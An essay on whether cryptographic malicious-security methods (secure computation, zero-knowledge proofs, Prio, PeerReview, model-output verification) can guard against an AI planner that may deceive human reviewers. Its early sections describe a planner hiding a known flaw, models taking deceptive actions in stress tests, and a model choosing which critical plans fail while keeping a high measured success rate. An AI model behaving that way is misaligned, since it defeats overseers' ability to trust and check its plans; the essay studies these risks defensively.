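# Do Malicious-Security Techniques Need a Formal Specification of Honest Behavior?

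## The comparison between a cheating party and a dishonest planner

A cryptographic protocol has malicious security if it protects the participants who follow its rules no matter how others cheat, including in ways nobody has thought of yet. Cryptographers developed the idea for parties with conflicting interests, such as rival firms that want to compute something together. AI safety researchers have since considered the case where the cheater is an AI system that proposes plans to people and may be trying to mislead them.

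It is unclear how far malicious-security techniques can be applied to a dishonest planner, because a cryptographer can state exactly what an honest participant would send at every step of a protocol, but nobody has an equally exact account of an honest plan for developing a drug or building a factory. People have a sense of what they want from such a plan, but most of it is unwritten.

### Parties that cheat

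The cheating party in this comparison comes from secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a result from their private inputs and reveal nothing beyond the result. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, by Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, describes how the field began as a theoretical curiosity in the 1980s and now helps engineers build real systems. For example, suppose four firms are bidding for a contract and have no auctioneer they all trust. They want to learn the highest bid and which firm made it, while keeping the losing bids secret.

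A protocol is a set of rules that specifies exactly which message each party sends at each step. In the auction, the rules might require every firm to send an encrypted bid first, and only then a number that helps decrypt the winning bid. A firm's bid, the random numbers it has drawn and the messages it has received so far together determine its one correct next message.

Cryptographers then classify parties by how badly they might behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from what it sees. For example, a firm might send every message correctly, then search the record for hints about its rivals' bids. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way. It might send nonsense, change its bid after seeing the other firms' messages, or stop answering halfway through.

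There are intermediate cases between these. *AgentCrypt* (2025), a paper on privacy among cooperating AI agents, models an AI agent as "semi-malicious", meaning it must follow the protocol but may choose its random numbers arbitrarily. Language models generate text partly at random, so this assumption covers the worst output that chance could produce. The assumption still requires a protocol for the agent to follow.

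Protocols defend against malicious parties largely with two tools, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. A commitment fixes a value that its owner can reveal later but cannot change, like a bid in a sealed envelope. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. For example, a firm could prove that its sealed bid is within its credit limit without revealing the bid. Protocol designers often combine the two tools. Each firm first commits to its bid and its random numbers, then attaches to every message a zero-knowledge proof that this is the message the protocol requires for the committed values. A firm that breaks the rules cannot produce the proof, so the others notice.

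A related idea comes from distributed computing, where many machines have to act as one system. A Byzantine fault is a failure in which a component misbehaves arbitrarily or maliciously, as when a server announces one winner of the auction to half of the firms and a different winner to the rest. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) gives the classical rule that a system of N components can withstand f such faults if N ≥ 3f + 1. A system therefore needs at least four servers to withstand one faulty server, and at least seven to withstand two. It keeps producing correct results without having to identify the faulty servers, which engineers call masking the fault.

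### Planners that may mislead

The planner in this comparison is an AI system that proposes plans, which people or other programs evaluate before anyone carries them out. This arrangement is central to the "open agency model" of Eric Drexler, who wrote on the subject at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. In his model, generative models write a variety of proposals in response to a prompt, and critics help to select among them, so most proposals are never carried out. Other agents carry out the selected plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors guide its revision. Drexler is thinking of large projects, such as building a factory or a communication system, but he notes that travel planning already works this way, with software suggesting itineraries before any reservations are made. The essay *Role Architectures* divides the same arrangement into roles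 for proposing, evaluating, selecting, enacting and updating plans.

Separating planning from action helps the evaluators, because a planner has to hand over a description clear enough for other components to act on, whereas an agent that does both can keep its plan hidden. Drexler thinks that people will be able to read these descriptions too, "with caveats". The caveats matter because, as he says, arbitrarily capable models could perform any or all of the roles. The people who approve a plan for a chemical plant may understand far less about chemical plants than the system that wrote it.

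Some bad plans are honest mistakes. The planner may have misjudged the ground under the factory, or it may have learned in training to produce plans that look good to people but are not. The essay *how to solve deception and still fail* argues that even if developers solved deception, so that the AI did not try to fool anyone, a planner trained on large amounts of human feedback could still propose a bad plan that people approve of.

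Other bad plans might come from a deceptive planner that knows about the weak ground, leaves it out, and writes the rest of the plan so that no reviewer will ask about it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports studies in which AI models went beyond ordinary errors and took strategic or deceptive actions when these helped to satisfy their goals. The cases come from stress tests, and CSIS adds that they do not show malicious objectives in deployed models. Still, they mean that a designer cannot simply assume the planner is acting in good faith.

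### Why the worst case matters

A low failure rate is less reassuring when a model may be deceptive than when it only makes errors, as the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out in its research agenda. Guarantees from learning theory usually promise success in a share 1 − ε of cases, where ε is a small error tolerance, and the standard theory treats the remaining failures as random. In the worst case for safety, the model is advanced enough to control where those failures occur.

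Suppose a planner writes 20,000 plans a year, 50 of them critical, and the allowed failure rate ε is one in a thousand, which permits 20 bad plans a year. If failures occur at random, the expected number of bad critical plans is 0.05 a year, or one every twenty years. A planner that chooses which plans fail can make 20 of the critical plans bad in the first year and still have a measured success rate of 99.9%.

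Testing gives only limited assurance. *AgentCrypt* observes that a score below 100% on a benchmark of attacks means that a known attack already works at least some of the time. A perfect score gives no assurance against a query crafted with the whole security system in mind. Early cryptography had a similar problem. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that designers defended their algorithms with heuristic arguments, and people considered an algorithm secure until somebody broke it. Formal definitions and proofs replaced that approach, and the definitions allow the adversary any strategy within a limit on its computing power.

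Malicious security is attractive because it covers any strategy a cheating party might use. The simplest example is an interactive proof, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier of a claim. Soundness is the property that protects the verifier, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) gives the standard definition. For every false claim and every strategy the prover might adopt, the verifier accepts with probability at most some small number δ. Repetition can make δ tiny. The paper cites a proof system with an error of 2^−σ, where the user picks σ, and setting σ = 40 brings the error below one in a trillion. The definition doesn't refer to the prover's motives or intelligence, so the same bound covers a mistaken prover and a lying one, and the verifier need not work out which it is facing.

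Such a guarantee for planners would be very valuable, and several proposals seek one. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes that inscrutable AI systems supply mathematical proofs that the actions they recommend are safe, since people can check a proof even if the system that wrote it is misaligned, meaning that it doesn't do what people want. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the AI model inside an agent as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in the system around it. deVadoss and Artzt compare malicious AI components to Byzantine nodes. The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* draws on cryptography's honest majority and considers an adversary that controls fewer than half of a group of models. The speaker admits to not knowing where the good models come from.

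The need for such guarantees depends on what sort of problem alignment turns out to be. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK institute, sketched two possibilities in an October 2025 talk, which Edmund Lau wrote up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*. In "Adversaria", capable systems find and exploit any gap between what people specified and what they intended, so a defense has to withstand the worst behavior available to the system. In "Basinland", alignment is hard but there is no adversary. Training that starts close enough to a good region of behavior tends to settle there, and several partial solutions can add up to a working one. Irving says we do not know which world we are in. The case for malicious security is strongest in Adversaria, where a gap in the specification also does the most damage.

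### The objection

The main objection to the comparison is based on that gap. A formal specification is a description of required behavior exact enough for a machine to decide whether a given behavior meets it. A protocol is a formal specification of how its participants should act, but people have no such specification for a planner. They would recognize a good and truthful plan on reflection, though they have not written down exactly what makes it one. This unwritten standard is the intended meaning of their request.

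1. Malicious-security techniques work by catching or masking departures from honest behavior.
2. Nobody can recognize a departure without an exact description of honest behavior to compare it with.
3. Nobody can write that description for a planner.
4. So the techniques do not carry over to planners.

The cryptographic tools make the opening premises look natural. In the auction, the zero-knowledge proof attached to each message is a proof about the protocol, so without the protocol the firm has no statement to prove. Definitions of security also rely on a specification. Cryptographers usually describe a task by what an imaginary trusted party would do, called the ideal functionality, and judge the real protocol against it. Villa and colleagues note that a cryptographic definition normally includes both a notion of security and a notion of correctness, which fixes how the algorithms behave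 when everyone runs them honestly.

Chen and colleagues raise this objection about proof systems. They write that classical results assume a computation with a well-defined mathematical form, such as a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer. Tasks in AI safety often lack that form. One of their examples is a language model drafting a long legal contract, where human judgment decides whether each passage is correct. They represent that judgment as an oracle, a function that one can query but not inspect. The classical single-prover results do not extend to computations that query an oracle. Chen and colleagues treat this as a problem to work on, not a reason to give up on proof systems.

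Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, has raised a more basic doubt. According to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), she first thought of applying cryptographic tools to alignment itself, but the goal was usually described as "aligning with human values". "I don't even know what that means," she said, adding that human values seem to be a moving target. For anyone writing the specification, this means that the phrase is too vague to turn into a test, and that a test that captured people's values exactly this year might be wrong by the next. Goldwasser was explaining a difficulty with a research goal, and the article does not report her drawing the conclusion in (4).

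Villa and colleagues come closest to asserting premise (3) outright. They write that a helpful answer must be both correct and useful, and that no algorithm can define either quality in complex, multi-purpose AI systems. In their example, a user asks an assistant about the next meeting, and it replies that the next meeting is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. The example doesn't prove that a definition is impossible, and they go on to build formal definitions anyway. To do so, they assume a predicate φ that returns true when a result is both helpful and harmless. Everything they prove about security is therefore relative to φ, and they expect users, developers and regulators to disagree about what φ should contain.

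Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, draw the boundary by setting rather than by task. In a closed world, such as a board game, the problem largely comes with a checker for the answer. In the open institutions where companies want to deploy agents, people start from a purpose they have only partly specified. A planner usually works in an open setting. Its users may have set an exact budget and a firm deadline, but this is compatible with premise (3). The premise concerns the rest of the standard: whether the plan is good, and whether its description leaves out anything the planner knows that the reviewers would want to hear.

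Premises (2) and (3) are the most open to evidence. They concern what each family of techniques needs in writing before it can work, and how much of that people can supply for a planner from programs, checks, rules and their own judgment. Premise (1) also needs testing, because some techniques may examine only the result, not the conduct that led to it.

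## What cryptography specifies exactly, and what it leaves to the parties

In a secure auction for a contract, the task is to announce the highest bid and the firm that made it, and the procedure is a protocol that lets the firms do this without an auctioneer. Cryptographers specify both exactly. They leave the inputs, which are the bids, to the firms, so a firm can follow the protocol perfectly and still bid an amount unrelated to what it thinks the contract is worth.

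This affects premise (2), because "honest behavior" can mean following the procedure or telling the truth. Malicious-security protocols depend on an exact description of the procedure, but they work without a description of the truth and do not force parties to tell it.

### The task

The standard definition of a secure auction compares the real auction with an imaginary one run by a trusted auctioneer. Cryptographers could instead list everything that must not happen, such as a firm learning a losing bid or two firms hearing different results, but Evans and colleagues consider this approach tedious and error-prone because nobody could tell when the list was complete.

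In the imaginary auction, each firm privately hands its bid to the auctioneer, who works out the result and announces it. The auctioneer's job is the ideal functionality, and somebody has to write it as a function. For four firms with bids x₁ to x₄, it could be:

F(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (b, w), where b is the largest bid and w is the lowest-numbered firm that bid b.

The word "lowest-numbered" settles ties. The firms may never have discussed ties, but F has to return something when two bids are equal. *Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Goldreich, 1998) also allows F to be random, so the auctioneer could break ties by tossing a coin, as long as F fixes the odds.

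The real auction has no auctioneer. The firms exchange messages according to a protocol π, while an adversary A controls the cheating firms and can make them send anything. The definition then puts a second adversary S, which cryptographers call a simulator, in charge of the same firms in the imaginary auction. S can do very little there. It can choose which bids to hand over, and it can read the announcement. The protocol is secure against malicious parties if:

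for every A there is an S such that REAL(π, A) and IDEAL(F, S) are indistinguishable, whatever the honest firms bid.

REAL and IDEAL each combine what the cheating firms saw with the results the honest firms received. "Indistinguishable" means that no feasible computation can tell the two apart, except with negligible probability. So anything a cheater can achieve by breaking the rules, it could also have achieved by choosing a bid and giving it to the auctioneer.

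For example, Evans and colleagues point out that an auction protocol could hide every bid and still let a firm turn a rival's encrypted bid of n dollars into an encrypted bid of n + 1 dollars without decrypting it. The definition rules this out because the cheater in the imaginary auction must hand over its bid before it learns anything about its rival's, so no simulator could outbid the rival by exactly one dollar every time.

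The definition specifies the task exactly but not the messages that the cheating firms should have sent. Under this definition, a departure from the protocol matters only through its effects. If a firm sends garbage and the others treat it as a bid of zero, the firm has departed from the protocol but achieved nothing that it couldn't have achieved by bidding zero.

For a planner, the trusted party would be an imaginary expert who always returns a good and truthful plan for the site. People can picture such an expert, but F has to be a function that a computer can evaluate.

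F can be specified exactly and still be the wrong function. If the firms chose a function that publishes every bid, a protocol for it could satisfy the definition without keeping any bid secret. Evans and colleagues give a subtler example from electronic voting, where the task looks like simple addition. A protocol can add up the votes correctly and privately but still let voters prove afterwards how they voted, which allows someone to bribe or threaten them. The standard definitions do not cover this, although cryptographers have since found a way to define resistance to coercion formally and achieve it.

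### The procedure

*How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) gave a general method for building protocols that meet the definition. Its algorithm takes the description of a game and produces a protocol for playing it without a trusted party, provided that more than half of the players are honest. The paper uses "game" broadly, with examples that include poker, negotiating a contract, "driving a car and simply living". But the algorithm needs a full description of the game: its possible states, the moves, what each player knows in each state, and the payoffs at the end. People can write that description for poker or an auction, but nobody has written one for simply living.

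The method first builds a protocol that is secure against semi-honest parties, then adds machinery that forces malicious parties to behave like semi-honest ones. One of its building blocks, oblivious transfer, makes clear why the added machinery is necessary. In oblivious transfer, a sender holds two secret bits, and a receiver reads one of them without the sender learning which. It works roughly as follows:

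1. The sender publishes a function f that anyone can compute but only the sender can reverse.
2. The receiver picks two random values, applies f to the one that corresponds to the bit it wants, leaves the other alone, and sends both.
3. The sender reverses f on both values, derives a masking bit from each result, and uses the two masking bits to hide its two secrets.
4. The receiver knows the reversed value only where it applied f itself, so it can unmask only that secret.

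A malicious receiver can apply f to both values and read both secrets. The sender can't tell from the message, because f only shuffles the set of possible values, and a shuffled random value looks just as random as an unshuffled one. The message is wrong only by comparison with the instructions and the random values that the receiver drew, which strongly supports premise (2).

Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs together detect such a departure. In the 1987 version, each firm commits to its bid and also splits the bid into pieces, which it distributes among the firms so that any majority can reconstruct the bid and no minority can learn anything about it.

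Next, each firm needs random numbers that it didn't choose and that its rivals can't see. Goldreich describes a way to produce them one bit at a time. The firm commits to a bit, and another party then replies with a bit of its own. The random bit is 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ. Neither party can steer the result, because the firm can't change its bit after seeing the reply and the other party replies without knowing the firm's bit. In the version the method uses, only the firm learns the result, and the other party receives a commitment to it.

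The firms then run the semi-honest protocol and prove each message correct. Write πᵢ for the next-message function of firm i, the program that computes the firm's one correct next message. Write Com(x; s) for a commitment to x that uses the random value s. When firm i sends a message m, it proves this statement:

There are values x, r, s and t such that

- c = Com(x; s),
- d = Com(r; t), and
- m = πᵢ(x, r, m₁, …, mₖ).

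Everyone knows the commitments c and d, the new message m, and the earlier messages m₁ to mₖ. Only the firm knows its bid x, its random numbers r, and the values s and t that open the commitments. The opening conditions hold the firm to the bid and random numbers it has already committed to. The last line, where πᵢ is the protocol's code, holds if m is the message that the protocol requires for that bid and those random numbers.

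A firm could not prove this statement if the last line were replaced with "m is what a fair-minded bidder would send." Goldreich and colleagues rely on their theorem that zero-knowledge proofs exist for every statement in NP, the class of claims that a computer can check quickly when it has the right evidence. Here the evidence is x, r, s and t, and the computer checks it by recomputing the commitments and running πᵢ. The theorem covers any protocol that somebody can write as an efficient program, but it cannot cover an unwritten standard.

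If secrecy did not matter, a firm could reveal its bid and random numbers, but its rivals would still need πᵢ so they could run it themselves and check the firm's messages. The accountability system PeerReview works in much the same way, checking logged messages against a reference program.

A firm may also stop sending messages. Under the 1987 method, the majority then reconstructs the firm's bid and random numbers and computes the rest of its messages, so the firm gains nothing by quitting. This reconstruction is impossible when most parties may be malicious, and protocols for that setting usually guarantee less. *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (Bartusek, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2024) describes a guarantee that each honest party either computes the function correctly or stops because it has detected cheating.

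One building block in their paper uses a much less detailed description of honest behavior. A party sends a message to all the others, each of them forwards what it received, and any party that sees two different versions stops. The recipients don't need to know what the message should have contained, only that everyone should receive the same one. Premise (2) is still correct here, but the exact description it calls for is that single rule.

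The description of a whole computation can be complete enough for a computer to verify the security proof. In *Computer-aided proofs for multiparty computation with active security*, Haagh, Karbyshev and colleagues (2018) used EasyCrypt, a program that checks cryptographic proofs, to verify the security of a protocol by Ueli Maurer that adds and multiplies secret numbers. They wrote the protocol in EasyCrypt's language and report that such code is usually not much longer than the informal version in a research paper, but is completely precise.

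Maurer's protocol finds cheaters without zero-knowledge proofs. Several parties hold copies of each piece of a secret, compare them, and complain about any mismatch. The party that dealt the pieces must then publish the disputed ones. Every comparison and complaint still follows written instructions. The machine-checked proof covers a single corrupt party, a narrower case than the 1987 theorem covers.

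### The inputs

The zero-knowledge statement requires only that some x fits the commitment, not that x is true in any sense. Goldreich and colleagues asked what stops a party from pretending that its private input is different. They answered by making each party announce an encoding of its input at the start and defining the input as whatever that encoding decrypts to. This stops a party from changing its input later, but doesn't ensure that it began with the right one.

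Goldreich later wrote more bluntly that "there is no way to talk of the correct input to the protocol". He lists three kinds of behavior that no protocol can prevent: refusing to take part, substituting a different input, and quitting early. The ideal model permits the first two because even a trusted party could not stop them. The ideal model in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Partial Fairness* (Beimel, Omri and Orlov, 2018) explicitly allows a corrupt party to send the trusted party its own input, any other input of the same length, or a notice that it is quitting. Evans and colleagues remark that inputs assigned to corrupt parties would be mere "suggestions".

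Suppose a firm thinks the contract is worth $10 million. It might bid $7 million, hoping for a bargain, or $12 million to keep a rival out of the market. In both cases it commits to the number, follows the protocol and proves every message correct. The simulator reproduces the effect by giving the auctioneer the same number. This definition therefore doesn't count the false valuation as a violation, and adding more cryptography under the same definition would not change that.

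The definition does require the firm to choose its bid without seeing the others. A semi-honest party has less freedom because, as Haagh and colleagues note, it must use the input it was given as well as send the correct messages. A protocol that forces malicious parties into semi-honest behavior therefore still lets them choose their own inputs.

Auction designers who want truthful bids get them through the price rule, and the cryptography makes sure that everyone applies that rule correctly. In a Vickrey auction, which Evans and colleagues describe, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose you value an item at $100 and the best rival bid is $80. Any bid above $80 wins the item for $80, so bidding less than $100 gains nothing and risks losing the item. If the best rival bid is $110, you can win only by paying $110 for something you value at $100. Bidding $100 is your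 best policy in both cases.

The first commercial use of secure multi-party computation divided the work in a similar way. Danish farmers bidding for contracts to produce sugar beets felt that their bids reflected their capabilities and costs, and they did not want to reveal these to Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor. Representatives of Danisco, the farmers' association and a research project jointly ran the auction as a three-party computation, which let them compute on the bids without exposing them. The computation did not check whether a bid matched a farmer's real costs.

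### Limiting the damage from a false input

A protocol can restrict an input even if it cannot ensure that the input is true. *Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) describes a system that does this for statistics about large numbers of users. The developer of a health app, for example, might want to know how many users have a certain condition without learning which ones.

In the simplest version, each phone holds a 1 if its user has the condition and a 0 otherwise. The phone splits this bit into random-looking shares, one for each of a few servers. With two servers and arithmetic modulo 101 (where numbers wrap around at 101), a phone could split a 1 into 37 and 65, which add up to 102, which is 1 modulo 101. Each server adds up the shares it receives from all the phones and publishes only its total. The two totals add up to the number of users with the condition, and neither server sees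 anyone's bit. The modulus must be larger than the number of phones, so a real deployment would use one far larger than 101.

This version is easy to sabotage. A malicious phone can split 40 into shares instead of 1, which raises the count by 40, and its shares look as random as everyone else's. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh note that an app developer might do this to inflate an app's apparent popularity and get it onto the store's front page.

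Prio stops such submissions with a validity predicate, a public function Valid(x) that equals 1 when x has an acceptable form. For a single bit, the servers need to know that x × (x − 1) = 0, which is true only if x is 0 or 1. The phone sends a proof that its hidden value passes, and the proof reveals nothing else about the value. It works by turning the calculation of Valid(x) into polynomials:

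1. The phone carries out the calculation and notes the two numbers that go into each of its M multiplications.
2. It encodes the left-hand numbers in a polynomial f and the right-hand numbers in a polynomial g, so that their product h = f × g encodes the results.
3. It sends each server a share of h, along with shares of two random starting values for f and g.
4. The servers rebuild their shares of f and g from what they hold, then test whether h equals f × g at a random point.

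If the phone has lied about any multiplication, h and f × g are different polynomials of degree at most 2M, so they agree at no more than 2M points. The servers draw their point from a set far larger than 2M, so they almost always catch the lie. This holds for any strategy the phone uses and any amount of computing power, as long as the servers are honest.

The check also takes little computation. For a survey of 434 true-or-false questions, the phone needed 26 milliseconds of computation, and the servers processed each submission in under 2 milliseconds on average. *PriRoAgg* (2024) adapts the technique to federated learning, in which many users jointly train a model on data that stays with them. Each user can prove that they applied an agreed calculation to their private data. According to Lib.rs' *Implementation of the Prio aggregation system core*, an open version of Prio serves a system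 that gathers private statistics from exposure notifications.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh call a system robust if malicious clients can affect the result only by misreporting their own data. If 300 of 1,000 users have a condition, one liar can change the count to 299 or 301, and forty liars working together can change it by at most 40. They can all pass the check, because it accepts any 0 or 1, whether or not it is true. In their example of a car that reports its speed, if the system allows speeds from 0 to 200 km/h, the servers will reject a report of 100,000 km/h, but a car traveling at 50 km/h can report 90.

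The predicate is a partial specification. It defines exactly what form an answer must take but not whether the answer is true, so the designers did not have to describe what an honest phone would report. An exact description of a small part of honest behavior is enough for a guarantee against malicious clients, which counts against the objection that lacking a complete description is fatal. Prio protects the result from malicious clients only if all the servers are honest, though it protects privacy if at least one is.

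How well a range check limits the harm from a false input also depends on what the servers compute. In a sum of 1,000 bits, one false entry changes the total by at most 1. If the servers instead computed the average speed of 1,000 cars, and the check accepted reports between 0 and 200 km/h, one false report could move the average by at most 0.2 km/h. If they computed the highest speed, a false report of 200 km/h would become the answer. A range check therefore offers less protection when one input can decide the result than when each input contributes only a little.

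### A planner's premises

Planners also work from inputs. A factory plan might assume that the ground can carry a certain load, that steel will cost a certain amount, and that a permit will arrive by May. These factual assumptions play the same role in the plan as bids do in an auction.

Even if engineers removed the main difficulty by writing down an exact procedure for designing foundations, full malicious security would ensure only that the planner reasoned correctly from its premises, not that the premises were true. The planner would commit to its premises and prove that every later step followed the procedure. Suppose the building weighs 6,000 tonnes and the ground can safely carry 5 tonnes per square meter, so the foundation needs an area of at least 1,200 square meters. If the planner commits to 30 tonnes per square meter instead, the procedure returns 200 square meters, and every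 proof is valid even though the foundation is one-sixth of the size it should be.

A Prio-style range check would help only a little. If the allowed range for the ground's bearing capacity is 1 to 60 tonnes per square meter, the check rejects absurd figures but accepts the false figure of 30. One wrong premise about the ground can also ruin the whole project, much as one false report can distort the highest speed more than the average. Limits on a planner's actions, such as invariants, can be worth having for other reasons, but a premise can fall within the allowed range and still be false.

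False inputs are also a more serious problem for planners than for auctions. A firm chooses its own bid, and the auction works whatever it chooses. But a planner ought to report the actual strength of the ground, because the plan fails if the report is false. Cryptographers can leave inputs to the parties because many of their tasks are useful for any inputs. People who rely on a planner need true inputs, so malicious security would cover less of what they want.

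People can apply unwritten standards when they choose their inputs to a protocol. In an election, officials specify exactly how to add up the votes, but nobody has to specify how a sensible person votes. A company could likewise require four of five reviewers to approve a plan before it goes ahead. A protocol could then protect the count against cheating without formally defining a good plan. Premise (3) would be true, but malicious security would still protect part of the process.

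That protection assumes that no one has manipulated the reviewers' judgments. The standard definition takes the honest parties' inputs as fixed and covers what cheaters can do given them. A deceptive planner can influence those inputs before the protocol runs by hiding the weak ground from honest reviewers. The protocol would then correctly count five votes that are sincere but mistaken.

Goldreich mentions one exception to the freedom to choose inputs. If the other parties can verify an input, a protocol can force a cheater either to use the correct input or to stay out. For the factory, an independent surveyor could measure the ground and sign the result, and the procedure could require every plan to use a signed measurement. The planner could then no longer replace 5 tonnes with 30, but the company would have to trust the surveyor instead, and somebody would have to know in advance that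 the ground was worth measuring.

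## Comparing behavior with a reference program

Many systems have no description of correct behavior apart from the software itself. The operator of a hundred file servers has the server program and perhaps a manual, but rarely a mathematical account of what every reply should be. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that catches misbehaving machines without such an account. It compares each machine's behavior with that of a reference program, whose outputs count as correct by definition.

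If a program is enough, premise (2) requires less than it seems. People often have a working program for a task they can't describe exactly, and an AI model is such a program.

### How PeerReview works

PeerReview applies to groups of machines, called nodes, that exchange messages and may belong to owners who don't trust each other. In one example, nodes lend each other storage. Each node has 10 units and must grant a request if enough are free. Suppose node B lends 5 units to A and then, before A returns them, lends 8 to C. Each borrower sees a normal reply, and only someone who knows about both loans can tell that B has promised 13 units but has only 10.

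Every node has a few other nodes as witnesses, who check it as follows:

1. The node logs every message it sends or receives, along with its other inputs. Each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the hash before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash.
2. The node attaches a signed copy of its latest hash to each message. The recipient sends back a signed hash of its own, which proves that it logged the message.
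3. Recipients pass the signed hashes to the node's witnesses, who ask the node for the log entries that connect them. If B kept one log for A and another for C, no single log would match both signatures.
4. A witness starts its own copy of the reference program from a saved state and feeds it the inputs in the log.
5. The witness compares the copy's outputs with the logged ones. In B's case, the copy has 5 units left when C asks for 8, so it puts the request on hold, whereas the log contains a grant.

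The witness now holds a log that B signed and that the program could not have produced. Any other node can replay the log and reach the same verdict, so the witness doesn't have to be trustworthy.

*The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2006), which sketches the design, says that a witness can check a node this way "without an explicit protocol specification". This is a smaller exception to premise (2) than it sounds. A program that always gives the same output for the same input is itself a formal specification, because a machine can run it and compare the results. PeerReview only removes the need for a separate specification document, and witnesses don't have to understand the program. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues) extends this kind of check to existing software in binary form, without modifying it.

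### Faults that a log can reveal

The 2006 paper defines exactly which faults the method can find. A node is detectably faulty if it sends a message that affects a correct node, directly or through other messages, and the history behind that message either could not have come from the program or contradicts the history behind another of the node's messages. A node is detectably ignorant if it is not detectably faulty but never acknowledges some message from a correct node.

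In PeerReview, witnesses expose a detectably faulty node because they have proof against it. They only suspect a silent node, since a slow network can look the same, and they drop the suspicion if the node answers. If faulty nodes hide each other's faults, PeerReview guarantees that the correct nodes will eventually expose, or permanently suspect, at least one of those involved. It also guarantees that they never expose a correct node.

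Replaying a node's log cannot expose a lie about the node's inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a storage node that falsely claims its disk is full. The log records the claim as an input, so a witness who replays it gets the same refusal that the node sent. Someone would have to inspect the disk to detect the lie. The 2007 paper adds the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a heavy gale. Nearby stations or a satellite image could expose the false report, but a replay could not. A replay would miss a planner's false figure for the strength of the ground for the same reason.

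The reference program can also permit behavior that its designers would dislike. Haeberlen and colleagues describe this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Suppose a cooperative storage system lets users choose how much space to contribute, and the program accepts zero. A user who contributes nothing defeats the purpose of the system, but PeerReview cannot expose them because they have followed the program. It can do so only after the designers notice the gap and add a minimum contribution to the program.

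### Costs and conditions

Detecting f faults this way takes only f + 1 machines, because a single correct machine can run the check. Masking the faults by outvoting the faulty machines takes 3f + 1. The 2006 paper also reports that a well-known masking protocol uses 18f² + 9f + 2 messages per request, while PeerReview uses f² + 3f + 2. When f = 2, these come to 92 and 12 messages.

The overhead is still considerable. When Haeberlen and colleagues gave each file server two witnesses, the servers' throughput fell to about a third, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. In an email system with five witnesses per node, average network traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Nodes can put off much of this work until quiet periods.

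Detection also comes after the fault, and both papers warn that it isn't enough when a fault does irreversible damage, such as deleting every copy of a document. This matters less for a planner, because people could finish the audit before anyone carries out the plan.

The method needs a trustworthy copy of the program, such as one signed by an authority that everyone accepts. For each node, at least one machine among the node and its witnesses must be correct. The program must also be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same outputs, and ordinary software often isn't. For example, the Linux file system in the experiment chose storage blocks partly at random, and making its behavior repeatable took a 467-line patch.

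Programs that use random numbers can meet this condition if the witness can reproduce the numbers. PeerReview saves the seed, the starting value from which a program generates its random numbers, so the witness's copy makes the same choices. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) points out that anyone who knows the seed can predict the node's future choices. If a node inspects accounts at random, for example, a cheat could learn which ones the node will inspect next. Letting the node pick a new seed after each audit does not solve this, because a dishonest node could pick one that suits it.

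They solve this with a calculation that anyone can do but only the node can reverse. The node and the others first agree on a starting value by a joint coin toss. In outline, the node then uses a secret key to take one cube root after another modulo a large number, and hashes each root into a random number. With a toy modulus of 33 and a starting value of 8, the roots are 2 and then 29. An auditor can check that 2³ is 8 and that 29³ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 33. With a realistic modulus, the auditor cannot work out the next root. Producing a random number took less than 20 microseconds, and checking one took less than 10.

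A later paper, Civit's *Crime & Punishment in Distributed Algorithms*, presents a method that also covers randomized protocols. In the worst case, its communication overhead grows with the square of the number of machines. The method detects only acts of commission, such as sending contradictory messages, and Civit argues that no method can detect mere silence.

### Checking which model wrote an answer

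The closest counterpart in AI is a check that a named model produced a given answer. Customers who pay for a large model cannot see whether the provider is running a cheaper version, such as one with its weights (the numbers learned in training) rounded to 4 bits. Providers also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and led to Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts.

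Their reference is an exact configuration: the model's architecture and weights, its numerical precision, the settings for random sampling, and the seed. Even so, replaying a prompt can give a different answer. Computers round when they add, so a long sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the hardware and the server's workload. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers, although the model always chose the token (a word or part of a word) that it scored highest.

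They therefore measure how far an answer departs from the replay. A model gives every possible next token a score ℓ. Many servers then add random noise g, multiplied by a setting T called the temperature, and choose the token with the highest total. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and calculate:

gap = (ℓ[v] + T × g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T × g[c])

Here v is the token the verifier would have chosen, and c is the token in the provider's answer. If they are the same, the gap is zero. If the totals are 14.20 and 14.19, rounding could easily explain the difference. If the totals are 14.20 and 9.00, the provider probably ran something else.

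More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the range seen on trusted hardware. With 300 tokens, the method separated 4-bit models from honest ones with a score above 0.999, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The detectors were evaluated at a false alarm rate of 1%, whereas PeerReview never exposes a correct node.

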